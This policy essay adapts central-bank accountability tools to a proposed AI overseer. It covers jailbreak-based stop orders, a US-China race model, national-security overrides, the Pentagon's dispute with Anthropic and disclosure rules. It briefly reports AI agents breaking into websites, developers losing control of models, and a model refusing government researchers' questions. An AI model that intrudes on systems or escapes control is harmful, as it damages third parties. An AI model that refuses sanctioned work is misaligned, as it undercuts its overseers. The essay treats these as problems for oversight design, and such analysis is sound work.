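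Reviewers would also find a stop order harder to judge than a loan. AIG's repayment was at least some evidence that the company's assets were worth what the Fed had thought, but a month without incident after a stop order would not show whether the order had prevented harm or been unnecessary.

Suppose that 1 in 20 reports of a jailbreak reveals a danger that would do $10 billion of damage, and that pausing a model for 18 days costs $200 million. The average damage per report is $500 million, so it makes sense to pause the model every time. Yet 19 of the 20 pauses will prove unnecessary, and a reviewer who looked only at results would condemn a sensible policy. If testers could recognise a false alarm within three days, the 19 unnecessary pauses would cost about $630 million in total instead of $3.8 billion.

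Reviewers should therefore ask what officials knew, or could quickly have found out, when they acted. In June the government could have tried Amazon's prompts on models that were already public, as Anthropic says it later did itself. If those models produced the same code, shutting down Fable 5 protected almost nobody. An AI law could require officials to run this comparison within a few days of any order based on a jailbreak, and to publish the result once that is safe.

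The terms for ending an order also need a limit. The Fed used AIG's desperation to obtain most of the company, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls after Anthropic promised to cooperate on future models. Starr could ask a judge whether the Fed had taken too much, but a developer whose best model is offline has little reason to sue over the conditions for getting it back. In Europe, the Commission can make a developer's promises binding through a formal decision. An American law could go further by limiting the terms to the danger that prompted the order, so officials couldn't use one jailbreak to bargain over every later model.

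Copying the Treasury's role in emergency lending would be less useful, because after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss both the overseer's leaders and the official who had to approve their order. A judge would be a better check. The Dodd-Frank Act sets a precedent with its rules for seizing a large financial company whose failure would endanger the whole system. If the company objects, the Treasury secretary has to ask a federal court in Washington, which gets 24 hours to rule. That is very little time to understand a large bank's accounts, and the government wins automatically if the court misses the deadline.

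An AI law could let the overseer stop a model for 72 hours on its own authority, but require a judge's approval to extend the order, with a new hearing every two weeks. The overseer should also have to give Congress its reasons within seven days, even if it has already lifted the order. Otherwise officials could escape review by lifting an order before anyone had time to examine it.

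## Rivalry between states and national-security overrides

The Commerce Department cited foreign military intelligence when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Politicians more often raise foreign rivalry as an argument against restricting models, because a country that slows its own developers may only help another country's developers. An AI overseer would hear both arguments, sometimes about the same model. Central bankers hear them much less often when they set interest rates, because a country that keeps inflation low gets most of the benefit itself.

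### Why a country can fight inflation alone

In a hypothetical example, two countries, A and B, each decide whether to show restraint. In monetary policy, restraint means keeping inflation low. A country that does this loses 2 units from lower output and gains 5 from stable prices, while its trading partner gains 0.5 from steadier trade.

In AI, restraint means slowing development. Say this costs a country 6 in delayed products and research. It also makes a worldwide catastrophe less likely, which is worth 4 to each country, whichever of them slowed down. A country that slows down alone loses another 3 in markets and military strength, and its rival gains that 3. With these invented numbers, the results for A and B are:

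| Who shows restraint | Monetary policy (A, B) | AI (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.5, 3.5 | 2, 2 |
| Only A | 3, 0.5 | −5, 7 |
| Only B | 0.5, 3 | 7, −5 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Country A does better by keeping inflation low, whatever country B does. Its payoff is 3 instead of 0 if B lets prices rise, and 3.5 instead of 0.5 if B doesn't. In AI, A does better by racing, whatever B does. Its payoff is 0 instead of −5 if B races, and 7 instead of 2 if B slows down. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 0, although each would get 2 if both slowed down.

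Countries sometimes compete through monetary policy. In the 1930s, several devalued their currencies partly to win exports from one another. But higher inflation doesn't give a country a lasting advantage over its neighbours, so its central bank rarely has to consider what a rival will do before raising interest rates.

### When slowing down alone still pays

In the AI example, a country that slows down alone gives up 6 and loses another 3 to its rival, so it gains overall if its own safety benefit is worth more than 9.

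The danger could be larger. If each country would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, a safety benefit of 4 means that slowing down reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points. A reduction of more than 0.9 points would justify a country slowing down even if its rival raced ahead.

More of the harm could be domestic, because a country whose developers lose control of their systems is likely to be among the first victims, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If slowing down also prevented 6 units of purely domestic harm, the total benefit would be 10, and the country should slow down.

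Restraint could also require little sacrifice. If a test before release sets a country back by 1, gives its rival nothing and brings a benefit of 4, it is worth doing. Protecting a model's weights from theft may even hurt the rival, which can no longer steal them. A country with a long lead can accept more restraint than one whose rival is a month behind.

Finally, suppose the rival, B, races if A races but might slow down if A does. A then expects to gain from slowing down if the chance that B does the same is above 5 in 7, or about 71 percent.

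Rivalry between states is a much better argument against a long national pause than against testing, security or incident reporting. An overseer that mainly examined models could do most of its work without an agreement with other countries. One that also controlled the pace of development would face objections about competition with China in nearly every decision.

### The Fed's nine years of pegged rates

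In wartime, a government can override even a central bank that has legal independence. In April 1942, at the Treasury's request, the Fed committed to holding the interest rate on short-term government bills at 3/8 percent, and it also capped the rate on long-term bonds at 2.5 percent. Rates in between included 7/8 percent for one-year debt, 2 percent for ten years and 2.25 percent for sixteen, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. Government borrowing raised the federal debt from $58 billion at the end of 1941 to $276 billion four years later.

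Romero writes in *The Treasury-Fed Accord* that the Fed had to buy large amounts of government debt with newly created money to keep interest rates low during World War II. As a result, it could no longer decide how much money to create. The governors made the commitment to low rates themselves, even though they already had 14-year terms. Chairman Marriner Eccles would have preferred to pay for the war with higher taxes, backed by wage and price controls, but he and his colleagues decided that winning the war mattered more.

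The peg remained after the war ended in 1945. Consumer prices rose 17.6 percent in the year to June 1947 and 9.5 percent the year after. The peg wasn't the only cause, because the government had also lifted wartime price controls in the summer of 1946. President Truman and his Treasury secretary, John Snyder, defended the peg as protection for people who had bought war bonds. Truman had bought bonds during the First World War and watched their value fall. But someone who held a bond paying 2.5 percent through those two years lost about 18 percent in purchasing power, even after collecting the interest.

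The Fed was afraid to resist the Treasury. In 1947 the directors of the Philadelphia Reserve Bank urged the Board to act against inflation. Hetzel and Leach quote the Board's reply in *The Fiftieth Anniversary of the Treasury-Fed Accord*. If the Fed raised the government's borrowing costs, the Treasury secretary would complain to the president, who would go to Congress, and the Fed's freedom would "in all probability be promptly terminated". The Treasury agreed to higher short-term rates from August 1947, largely because banks were selling bills that paid 3/8 percent to buy one-year debt that paid 7/8, but nobody challenged the 2.5 percent cap.

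The Korean War began in June 1950, and by February 1951 inflation had reached an annual rate of 21 percent. The Fed's officials concluded that financing another war in the same way would push prices up even faster, so the war did not strengthen the Treasury's position as might have been expected. At the end of January, Truman called the whole Open Market Committee to the White House. Afterwards his staff announced that the committee had promised to support government bonds, but it had made no such promise. Eccles gave the committee's own record of the meeting to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*.

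The Fed then told the Treasury that it would stop maintaining the peg on 19 February. Snyder was in hospital for eye surgery, so his assistant William McChesney Martin negotiated for the Treasury. Under the Accord announced on 4 March 1951, the Fed would briefly support the price of five-year notes and then leave the bond market alone. Federal Reserve History's *From WWII to the Treasury-Fed Accord* adds that the White House forced out the Fed's chairman, Thomas McCabe, and replaced him with Martin. To general surprise, Martin defended the Fed's independence. Even so, until the mid-1970s the Fed often avoided changing interest rates around large sales of government debt.

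The Fed's legal protections mattered in the end. Truman declined to reappoint Eccles as chairman in 1948, but Eccles stayed on as a governor and was still there to release the record. Published inflation figures also made the harm from the peg obvious. An AI overseer could give its members long terms and publish its minutes, but it would have no monthly figure showing how much a wartime concession was harming the public.

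### How bank regulators slowed a race

Bank capital rules resemble AI safety rules more than interest rates do, because a country with strict rules can lose business to a lenient one. Suppose a bank has $1 billion from its owners, who want a return of $150 million a year. If regulators require capital equal to 8 percent of its loans, it can lend $12.5 billion and needs a profit of 1.2 percent on them. If they require only 4 percent, it can lend $25 billion and needs 0.6 percent. A bank under the lenient rule can therefore charge less for loans than one under the strict rule, but it will fail after losing a smaller share of what it lent.

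In the early 1980s each country set its own capital rules, and Japanese banks were expanding quickly with little capital. American regulators worried that stricter rules would drive business abroad. In 1982 Mexico stopped paying its debts, which threatened several of the largest American banks. Congress responded in 1983 by telling regulators to set minimum capital levels and to press other countries to strengthen theirs. American banks that faced tougher rules now had a reason to want the same for their foreign competitors.

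In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint standard for bank capital. Banks from other countries might have had to meet it to do business in New York and London. Japan won a concession that let its banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards part of the requirement. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, made up of central bankers and supervisors from a dozen rich countries, agreed that internationally active banks should have capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. Loans to companies counted in full, most home loans counted at half their value, and loans to the governments of rich countries did not count at all.

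No treaty backed the agreement. It worked partly because the supervisors already knew one another and could check a ratio from a bank's accounts. The threat of losing access to two indispensable markets mattered at least as much. In the AI table, a penalty of more than 5 for racing alone would have a similar effect, because if A slowed down, B would do better by slowing down too.

American banking rules came before the international ones, which is some evidence against waiting for China to agree before regulating anything. But Japan was an ally whose banks badly wanted to operate in New York, while China's own market is enormous and its developers already can't rely on access to American chips. A Basel-style agreement on testing and security therefore looks more achievable among the United States, Europe, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Lumiere would add a United Nations body, modeled on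 the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to set global AI standards and inspect countries that consent, though the countries most tempted to race would be the least likely to do so.

### The race in 2026

In July, a Chinese release affected American policy within days. The start-up Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American systems, and AI-related shares fell. Eastland and Cook reported that US officials then sped up work on clearer rules for the industry. David Sacks called the model "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", including by pushing for government approval of models. Bessent's plan for a regulator like FINRA, then under review, would have been more predictable than June's restrictions and given companies a larger role. In this case, competition sped up work on a regulator but also strengthened the argument for a lenient one.

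Companies feel the same pressure, which Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge to pause. In September Dario Amodei called for developers to coordinate on the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate. The table helps explain why he asked for coordination. Anthropic promised on its own to let outside evaluators into its offices because doing so would lose it little ground, but slowing down alone would have lost it much more. Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development without waiting for 2027.

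At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi risks little by taking this position while China is behind, since a joint slowdown would also slow the United States.

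### A channel for reporting incidents

The two governments have made some progress on communication. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the talks would take place by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. China's foreign ministry confirmed both parts, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

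Before the Shenzhen summit, Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. He listed its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and establishing the direct channel (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*), so the channel seems not to have been working by then. After the summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

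Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. A likely example is an AI agent that broke into websites in the other country. Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting rule, so the United States has no general federal requirement for companies to report serious AI incidents.

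Triolo also thinks the channel would need technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes or new regulators. An independent overseer would suit this job because its staff could keep exchanging warnings during a trade dispute. But it could not negotiate a slowdown, because that would be foreign policy. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks even the current talks may be near the limit of what the relationship allows. Better communication may raise the chance that one country's restraint leads the other to follow, but probably not to the 71 percent in the earlier example.

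### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also invoke national security against a company's safeguards. The Pentagon wanted access to Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to their use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to bar contractors from using its products in their military work.

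Hegseth applied the label under two laws, which helps to explain why a California judge ruled against it in August and an appeals court in Washington upheld it in September. The California judge read the first law as requiring a danger from an adversary. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to prove hostile intent. Unlike the California judge, the Washington majority also found that the label had nothing to do with Anthropic's advocacy.

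The Pentagon made a serious argument that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable and resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery.

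The most worrying part of the ruling for an AI overseer is that the court called it harmless for the Pentagon to skip steps the law required before imposing the label. Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. As MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports, they pointed out that Hegseth announced the label four days before he signed the formal decision, and argued that he had found the reasons afterwards. They also warned that developers would avoid adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted.

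The case is still open. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November not to rehear it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

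An overseer would not have prevented this dispute, because even if it required every developer to build in a safeguard, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy from a company that complied. Congress could close this gap by stating that obeying the overseer never counts as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon would then have to take its objection to the overseer or the president.

### Three designs for an override

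A president who believes a war is at stake will look for a way around an independent overseer. If the overseer had suspended a model that the military uses to defend its networks, a national-security override would let the president lift the suspension.

Lumiere's draft provides no override, so on paper his commission would keep all its independence. But he also wants the government to use its existing export controls and sanctions against hostile foreign AI projects. The Commerce Department could apply those controls to a model the commission had certified, as it applied them to Anthropic's models in June. A president would find it harder to revive a model the commission had stopped, because he would have to persuade the members, fire them or go to Congress. The Fed had no formal override in 1942 either. Its members gave way because they agreed that the war came first, and without a written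 procedure, nobody had to set an end date.

A secret directive would leave the overseer with the least independence. If the overseer certified 100 models and approved two of them on secret orders, the public and the foreign agencies that rely on its certificates couldn't tell which two, so they would have reason to doubt all 100. Members who disagreed could not go public, as Eccles did in 1951, without breaking the law. Such orders can stay hidden for years. Britain's Telecommunications Act of 1984 let ministers give telephone companies secret instructions on security grounds, and the intelligence agencies used these instructions to collect communications records in bulk. The government admitted this only in November 2015, and a tribunal later ruled that the collection had been unlawful until then.

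Some central banks are instead subject to a written, public override. The British Treasury can give the Bank of England instructions on interest rates in "extreme economic circumstances". The order must go before Parliament, lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it, and ends after three months in any case. Canada's finance minister can give the Bank of Canada a written directive, but must publish it and say how long it will last. Neither government has used its power. A minister who did would be publicly overruling the central bank, and investors would probably demand higher interest rates.

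| Override | Who learns of it | When it ends | What remains of the overseer's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody, if the pressure is informal | No set date | Complete on paper, but open to dismissals and other security powers |
| Secret directive | The president and the overseer | When the president decides | Little, because every decision becomes suspect |
| Written and time-limited | Congress at once, the public soon after | After 30 days unless Congress extends it | Most of it, except in the decision overruled |

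A written override would suit an AI overseer best. The president would sign an order that named the model, identified the decision being replaced and gave the reasons. Congress would receive the order within two days, with any secret details going to the intelligence committees. The overseer's original decision would stay on the public record. The order would lapse after 30 days unless Congress passed a law to extend it. This is safer than letting Congress cancel the order, because the president could veto a cancellation. After the Anthropic ruling, the law should also say that an order is void if the president skips any of these steps.

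A deadline protects the public only if the decision can be reversed. A developer could publish a model's weights within thirty days, and no later vote could bring them back. The override should therefore let the military use a suspended model on its own secure computers, but never let anyone publish or export the weights.

Congress might also extend an order too readily. In 1947 the Fed's Board expected Congress to side with the Treasury, so a monthly vote might not have ended the interest-rate peg any sooner. A president could also avoid the procedure by firing members until the rest gave in. But the firings would be public and could not change test results that a separate body had already published.

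## Which ways of holding central banks to account would work for AI

Central banks rely heavily on publishing information to account for decisions that politicians can't reverse. They also use hearings, audits, ethics rules and reviews after failures. Each of these methods depends on conditions that AI oversight may not meet.

### Names beside the votes

The Bank of England's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee publishes its minutes with each interest-rate decision and names who voted which way. Since November 2025, each member has also added a short paragraph explaining their vote. The Bank of Canada decides by consensus, so it has no votes to publish. Its *Summary of Governing Council deliberations* (2026) names the seven people who took part in January's decision and describes their discussion collectively.

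Recorded votes make it easier to see whether anyone disagrees. Katz and Miran think too few people at the Fed do. They blame groupthink for major policy errors and cite Jeffrey Lacker, a former head of the Richmond Fed, who argued that groupthink contributed to the Fed's mistakes in 2021.

An AI overseer should publish how each commissioner voted, even though this is safe only for commissioners who can't be fired over their votes. After *Slaughter*, a president who wanted a model released could read the minutes to find out which commissioners to dismiss. Keeping the names secret wouldn't protect them, because the president could ask them how they voted. It would only stop the public from seeing why someone had been fired.

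Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would decide alone, so there would be no votes to record. The law should require the secretary to publish the staff's recommendation with the decision, so readers can see when the two differ.

### Full records, released later

The Fed publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting on interest rates and a full transcript after about five years. Most members of its Open Market Committee didn't know until 1993 that staff kept transcripts, so researchers could compare how members talked before and after they found out. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage reported in 2008 that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found in 2018 that less experienced members conformed more after the discovery but also came better prepared, and judged that the preparation mattered more.

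Central banks can release records after a delay because a five-year-old discussion of interest rates can't move markets. Secrets about AI stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A developer's training methods may be worth little after three years, but instructions for making a virus more contagious will be as dangerous in 2040 as they are now. An overseer's staff would therefore have to set a release date for each part of a record when they write it.

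Five years is too long to wait before publishing the commissioners' arguments, because by then the model would be obsolete and some of the officials would have left. It would be better to publish them after one year, with technical secrets removed.

### Hearings on a fixed schedule

The Fed's chair and its vice chair for supervision each testify to both houses of Congress twice a year. Regular hearings let legislators check whether officials did what they said they would. At her confirmation hearing in 2025, Michelle Bowman promised senators an independent review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that she told Congress in February 2026 that the review had begun.

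Senators already have the inflation figures when they question the Fed's chair, but they might know only what an AI overseer had chosen to tell them. The separate testing body should therefore publish its results two weeks before each hearing, and its head should testify on the same day as the overseer. Congress would also need a closed session for secret findings, and some staff who could understand them.

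### A letter after each miss

The governor of the Bank of England must write to the chancellor, who runs the Treasury, if British inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2 percent target. The letter must explain why inflation moved and what the Bank is doing about it, as the Bank's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026) sets out. The Treasury has required these letters since 1997, according to HM Treasury's *Inflationary targets*, but no governor had to write one until 2007. There were at least four exchanges between June 2025 and April 2026.

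In the latest of these, Bailey (2026) explained that inflation had risen from 3.0 percent in February to 3.3 percent in March, mostly because war in the Middle East had made motor fuel more expensive. The chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), acknowledged the Bank's forecast that inflation would dip and then return to 3.3 percent in the third quarter. Politicians who have acknowledged a forecast in writing will find it harder to claim that nobody warned them.

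The letters also let outsiders check earlier forecasts. In September 2025 the chancellor noted that the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4.0 percent (HM Treasury, *CPI inflation*, 2025). HM Treasury's December reply gave the peak as 3.8 percent. But a letter carries no penalty, and four in less than a year can start to look routine.

An AI overseer has no single target to miss, so Congress would have to list the events that require a letter. These might include a developer failing a shutdown drill, testers finding a serious danger in a model the overseer had approved, or the overseer missing a testing deadline. The testing body, not the overseer, should decide whether a listed event has happened.

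The list has to be short enough that people keep reading the letters. Monthly drills at five developers would add up to 60 a year. If 5 percent failed, the overseer would write three letters a year about drills, which seems about right. If 20 percent failed, it would write 12, and Congress should probably hold a hearing instead. The congressional committees should also have to reply. If the overseer wrote that it had missed a deadline because it was ten testers short, legislators would have to say publicly whether they would fund them.

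### Canada's five-year agreement

Canada's government and central bank renegotiate the inflation target every five years. On 5 November 2026 they agreed to keep it at 2 percent from January 2027 to December 2031. The Bank of Canada's *Renewing Canada’s monetary policy framework* describes several years of preparation, including research on housing costs and supply shocks, a workshop with outside experts and a public consultation.

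Renewal can change the mandate. The Star's *Bank of Canada renews 2% inflation target* (2021) reports that the government kept the 2 percent target in 2021 but allowed the Bank to overshoot it moderately to support employment. The renewal talks also don't seem to make officials afraid to raise rates. The Bank raised its interest rate on 28 October, eight days before the renewal was announced (Lord, *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal*, 2026).

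Periodic renewal of the mandate is the most useful central bank practice for the value choices in AI policy. At each renewal, elected politicians could reconsider how much risk to accept, which harms count and who gets early access to restricted models. The overseer would have to publish evidence on each question first, as the Bank of Canada does before its own mandate is renewed.

Five years would be too long between renewals of the mandate, because the models would have changed so much. Renewing it every year would bring back the short-term pressures that independence is meant to reduce. Three years is a reasonable compromise.

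The harder problem is what happens to the old mandate if politicians can't agree on a new one. Canada's government and central bank can renew their agreement without a vote in Parliament, but an American renewal would need a new law. If the old mandate expired, developers could escape oversight by persuading a few senators to delay the renewal. If it continued automatically, Congress might never review it again. Congress could keep the old mandate in force but guarantee a vote on a new one, as it has guaranteed votes on some trade agreements. Either chamber could still avoid the vote by changing its own rules.

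### Auditors and inspectors general

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, can audit how the Fed supervises banks but not how it sets interest rates. On 28 April 2023, seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the GAO published an account of the regulators' actions. The Fed also has an inspector general, an internal investigator appointed by the Fed's chair. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators asked the inspector general whether Bowman's new review had broken any rules or wasted public money.

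The main check on Lumiere's proposed AI commission would be an inspector general who reports to Congress. That check has looked weaker since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't give the inspectors their jobs back.

The GAO is a safer choice, because only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. The GAO can audit bank supervision, and it should likewise be able to audit all of an AI overseer's work once each decision is final. To check more than whether the paperwork was complete, it would need staff with security clearances who could rerun a test, and the overseer would have to keep the original test logs.

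### What officials may own

Robert Kaplan and Eric Rosengren, who ran the Dallas and Boston Reserve Banks, announced they were leaving on the same day in September 2021. News reports had revealed that both traded actively in 2020, while the Fed was rescuing financial markets. Rosengren cited his health. Katz and Miran complain that Fed officials face pressure to resign over trades like these but not over "ruinous policy errors".

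The Fed then barred its senior officials from buying individual shares or bonds, cryptocurrencies, or single-industry funds. Officials must give 45 days' notice of a trade and hold what they buy for at least a year. The rules haven't stopped every violation. Adriana Kugler, a governor who resigned in August 2025, reported prohibited trades in filings released that November.

Congress could apply investment rules like the Fed's to AI officials now, regardless of who can fire them. But the Fed's rules are based on the assumption that a broad fund creates no serious conflict of interest, which is doubtful for AI. Suppose companies that build models or supply their chips make up 30 percent of a stock index. An official with $500,000 in a fund that tracks the index has $150,000 invested in those companies. AI officials would need to hold funds that exclude these companies, or government bonds.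 The rules should also ban bets on prediction markets, where an official who knew a model's release date could bet on it.

### Two reviews of the same bank failure

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led its first review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The Federal Reserve (2023) summary blames the bank's managers first, then its supervisors. Barr also criticised looser rules adopted in 2019 and a shift towards less assertive supervision. According to KQED, he had taken over in July 2022 from Randal Quarles, who oversaw those changes. Barr was therefore partly blaming his predecessor's policies for a failure that happened after he had been in charge for eight months.

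Bowman, who had voted for the 2019 changes, called for an outside review in June 2023. After she took over Barr's job, the Fed hired the consulting firm Starling. The review's initial findings, which she announced in September 2026, were that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, but that staff were afraid to act without certainty and unsure who had the authority. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that, according to Bowman, the review cleared the regulatory changes and Quarles of causing the delays. American Banker notes that Quarles has done work for Starling, and Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history". The Fed did not release the full report alongside the findings.

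Both reviews found that supervisors saw serious problems and acted too late. That conclusion deserves the most confidence, because the people in charge of the reviews had opposite reasons to shift blame. But the accounts differ on basic facts. Bowman said in October that none of 54 formal supervisory findings since 2019 addressed the bank's core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. Barr's earlier report described several findings from November 2021 about how the bank managed its cash.

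In 2023, after the Bank of England's forecasts had badly underestimated inflation, its board of directors asked Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, to review them because he had less at stake than an insider would have had. His April 2024 report criticised outdated software and made 12 recommendations, and the Bank promised to act on all of them.

Wilkins wants central banks to commit in advance to outside reviews and to publishing the lessons. An American rule already works this way for bank failures. If a failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general must review it, so no official can decide that a review is unnecessary.

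An AI law could require a review whenever, say, an approved model causes a death or a developer loses control of one. Congress could appoint a panel of outside reviewers before anyone knows which failure they will study. The developer would have to preserve a copy of the model and its activity logs, since reviewers can't reconstruct what a deleted model did. The panel, rather than the overseer, should publish the report.

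| Mechanism | What it relies on | Does AI oversight have this? | Main change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and recorded votes | Members who are safe after voting | Probably not in the US | Publish staff advice too | Useful, but exposes members to dismissal |
| Delayed full records | Secrets that expire | Only some do | Separate release dates | Works with changes |
| Scheduled testimony | Independent evidence | Little so far | Test results two weeks before | Works with changes |
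| Open letter | A measurable miss | No single target | A short list of events | Works for specific failures |
| Mandate renewal | Politicians who can agree | Doubtful in Congress | Three-year cycle, guaranteed vote | Best for value choices |
| Audits | Complete records and skilled auditors | Partly | GAO access to test logs | Strong if the GAO does them |
| Investment limits | Safe alternatives | Yes, outside broad funds | Ban AI holdings and bets | Ready to copy |
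| Reviews after failure | A neutral reviewer and surviving evidence | Not guaranteed | Standing panel, preserved models | Strong with changes |

### A two-page notice for one release

Suppose Congress has told the overseer to refuse any model that gives dangerous help in more than 2 percent of expert testers' attempts to get advice on biological weapons. A developer called Northgate wants to release a model called Heron. The overseer approves Heron and publishes a two-page notice.

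| Part of the notice | What the public reads | What the overseer withholds | Who can read the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approved 4–1, with names. Customers may use Heron on Northgate's servers, but Northgate may not publish the weights. | Nothing | Everyone has the full text |
| Biological test | Dangerous help in 6 of 1,200 attempts, or 0.5 percent. The likely range is 0.2 to 1.1 percent. | Questions, answers and the way past the safeguards | Cleared testers, GAO auditors and members of two congressional committees |
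| Protection from theft | Outside hackers found one weakness, which Northgate fixed. | Details of the weakness and the network | Northgate, cleared testers and GAO auditors |
| Training | Computing power, to the nearest power of ten | Model design, training data and methods | Northgate, testers, GAO auditors and a judge in any appeal |
| Dissent | One commissioner wanted two more weeks to test Heron with laboratory-planning software. The majority required Northgate to keep that feature off until testers finish. | Names of staff who raised concerns | GAO auditors |
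| Conditions | Testers will repeat the test monthly. Approval ends if the result exceeds 2 percent. | Dates of surprise tests | The testing body |

The notice would end with a list of everything the overseer left out, with the reason for each omission and the date when the item would be released or reconsidered. Northgate's training methods might stay secret for three years. The dangerous answers would have no release date, but auditors would check every five years whether they still needed protection.

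Even the test result gives criminals some information. A criminal who could match the testers' 0.5 percent success rate would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer in 200 attempts. The overseer should still publish the figure, because readers can't judge the decision without it and Northgate can watch for accounts that keep trying. Revealing the method that worked would be much more dangerous.

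Northgate would be tempted to call everything a trade secret. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so cautious officials might accept those claims. Congress should therefore list the results that every notice must contain. Northgate could have five days to object to anything else in a notice, and a judge would settle disputes.

Bank supervisors keep much more information secret, partly because news of a weakness can make depositors withdraw their money. AI developers have no depositors, so this doesn't give them a reason to hide a bad test result.

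### A body that can publish but can't stop anything

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with disclosure and adding legal powers later. AI companies, and the organisations that fund, regulate or use their systems, would answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who answers for approving it? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

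Each answer must contain a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop a system. An organisation that has neither used nor tested that power must say so. A small private body would publish the answers, judge whether they met these requirements, and list the organisations that hadn't answered. It would have five to seven members, none of them from the companies it judged. Only a majority of the other members could remove a member, so a president couldn't.

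Companies and investors would pay into a common fund, with no contributor providing more than 20 percent. Five developers paying equally would just meet that limit. If one left, the other four would each have to pay 25 percent, so the body would need investors or other contributors from the start. The body would close after two years if no AI laboratory or investment fund took part.

A developer could meet the body's requirements even if its control over a model were very weak. It could say that only its chief executive can stop a model, give the date when that rule took effect, report zero stops, and admit that nobody has tested the procedure. Customers and journalists would still know about the weakness before an accident, and the company couldn't later claim that a committee had been in charge.

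Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that explaining a decision isn't the same as facing consequences for it. They expect customers, insurers and investors to impose those consequences by avoiding companies that don't answer. One of their precedents is Sweden's Council on Legislation, whose senior judges say publicly whether a proposed law is sound. They can't block it, but parliament reads their opinion before voting. The AI body's readers would have less control over what a developer does next than parliament has over a proposed law. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

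The Fed's trading scandal shows that disclosure can hold officials to account without a legal penalty. Kaplan and Rosengren left within weeks of the disclosure, before any investigation had found that they broke the law. But the facts were simple and concerned named people, whom the Fed could easily replace. Anthropic's pledge to pause training was just as public, but the company dropped it when keeping it became expensive.

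Suppose an unfavourable judgement from the oversight body would cost a developer 1 percent of its $10 billion in annual revenue, or $100 million. The developer would gladly name a responsible official or run a shutdown drill to avoid that loss, but it wouldn't delay a model if the delay would cost $500 million. Disclosure alone is therefore most likely to produce inexpensive improvements, and least likely to work when stopping would cost a company a great deal.

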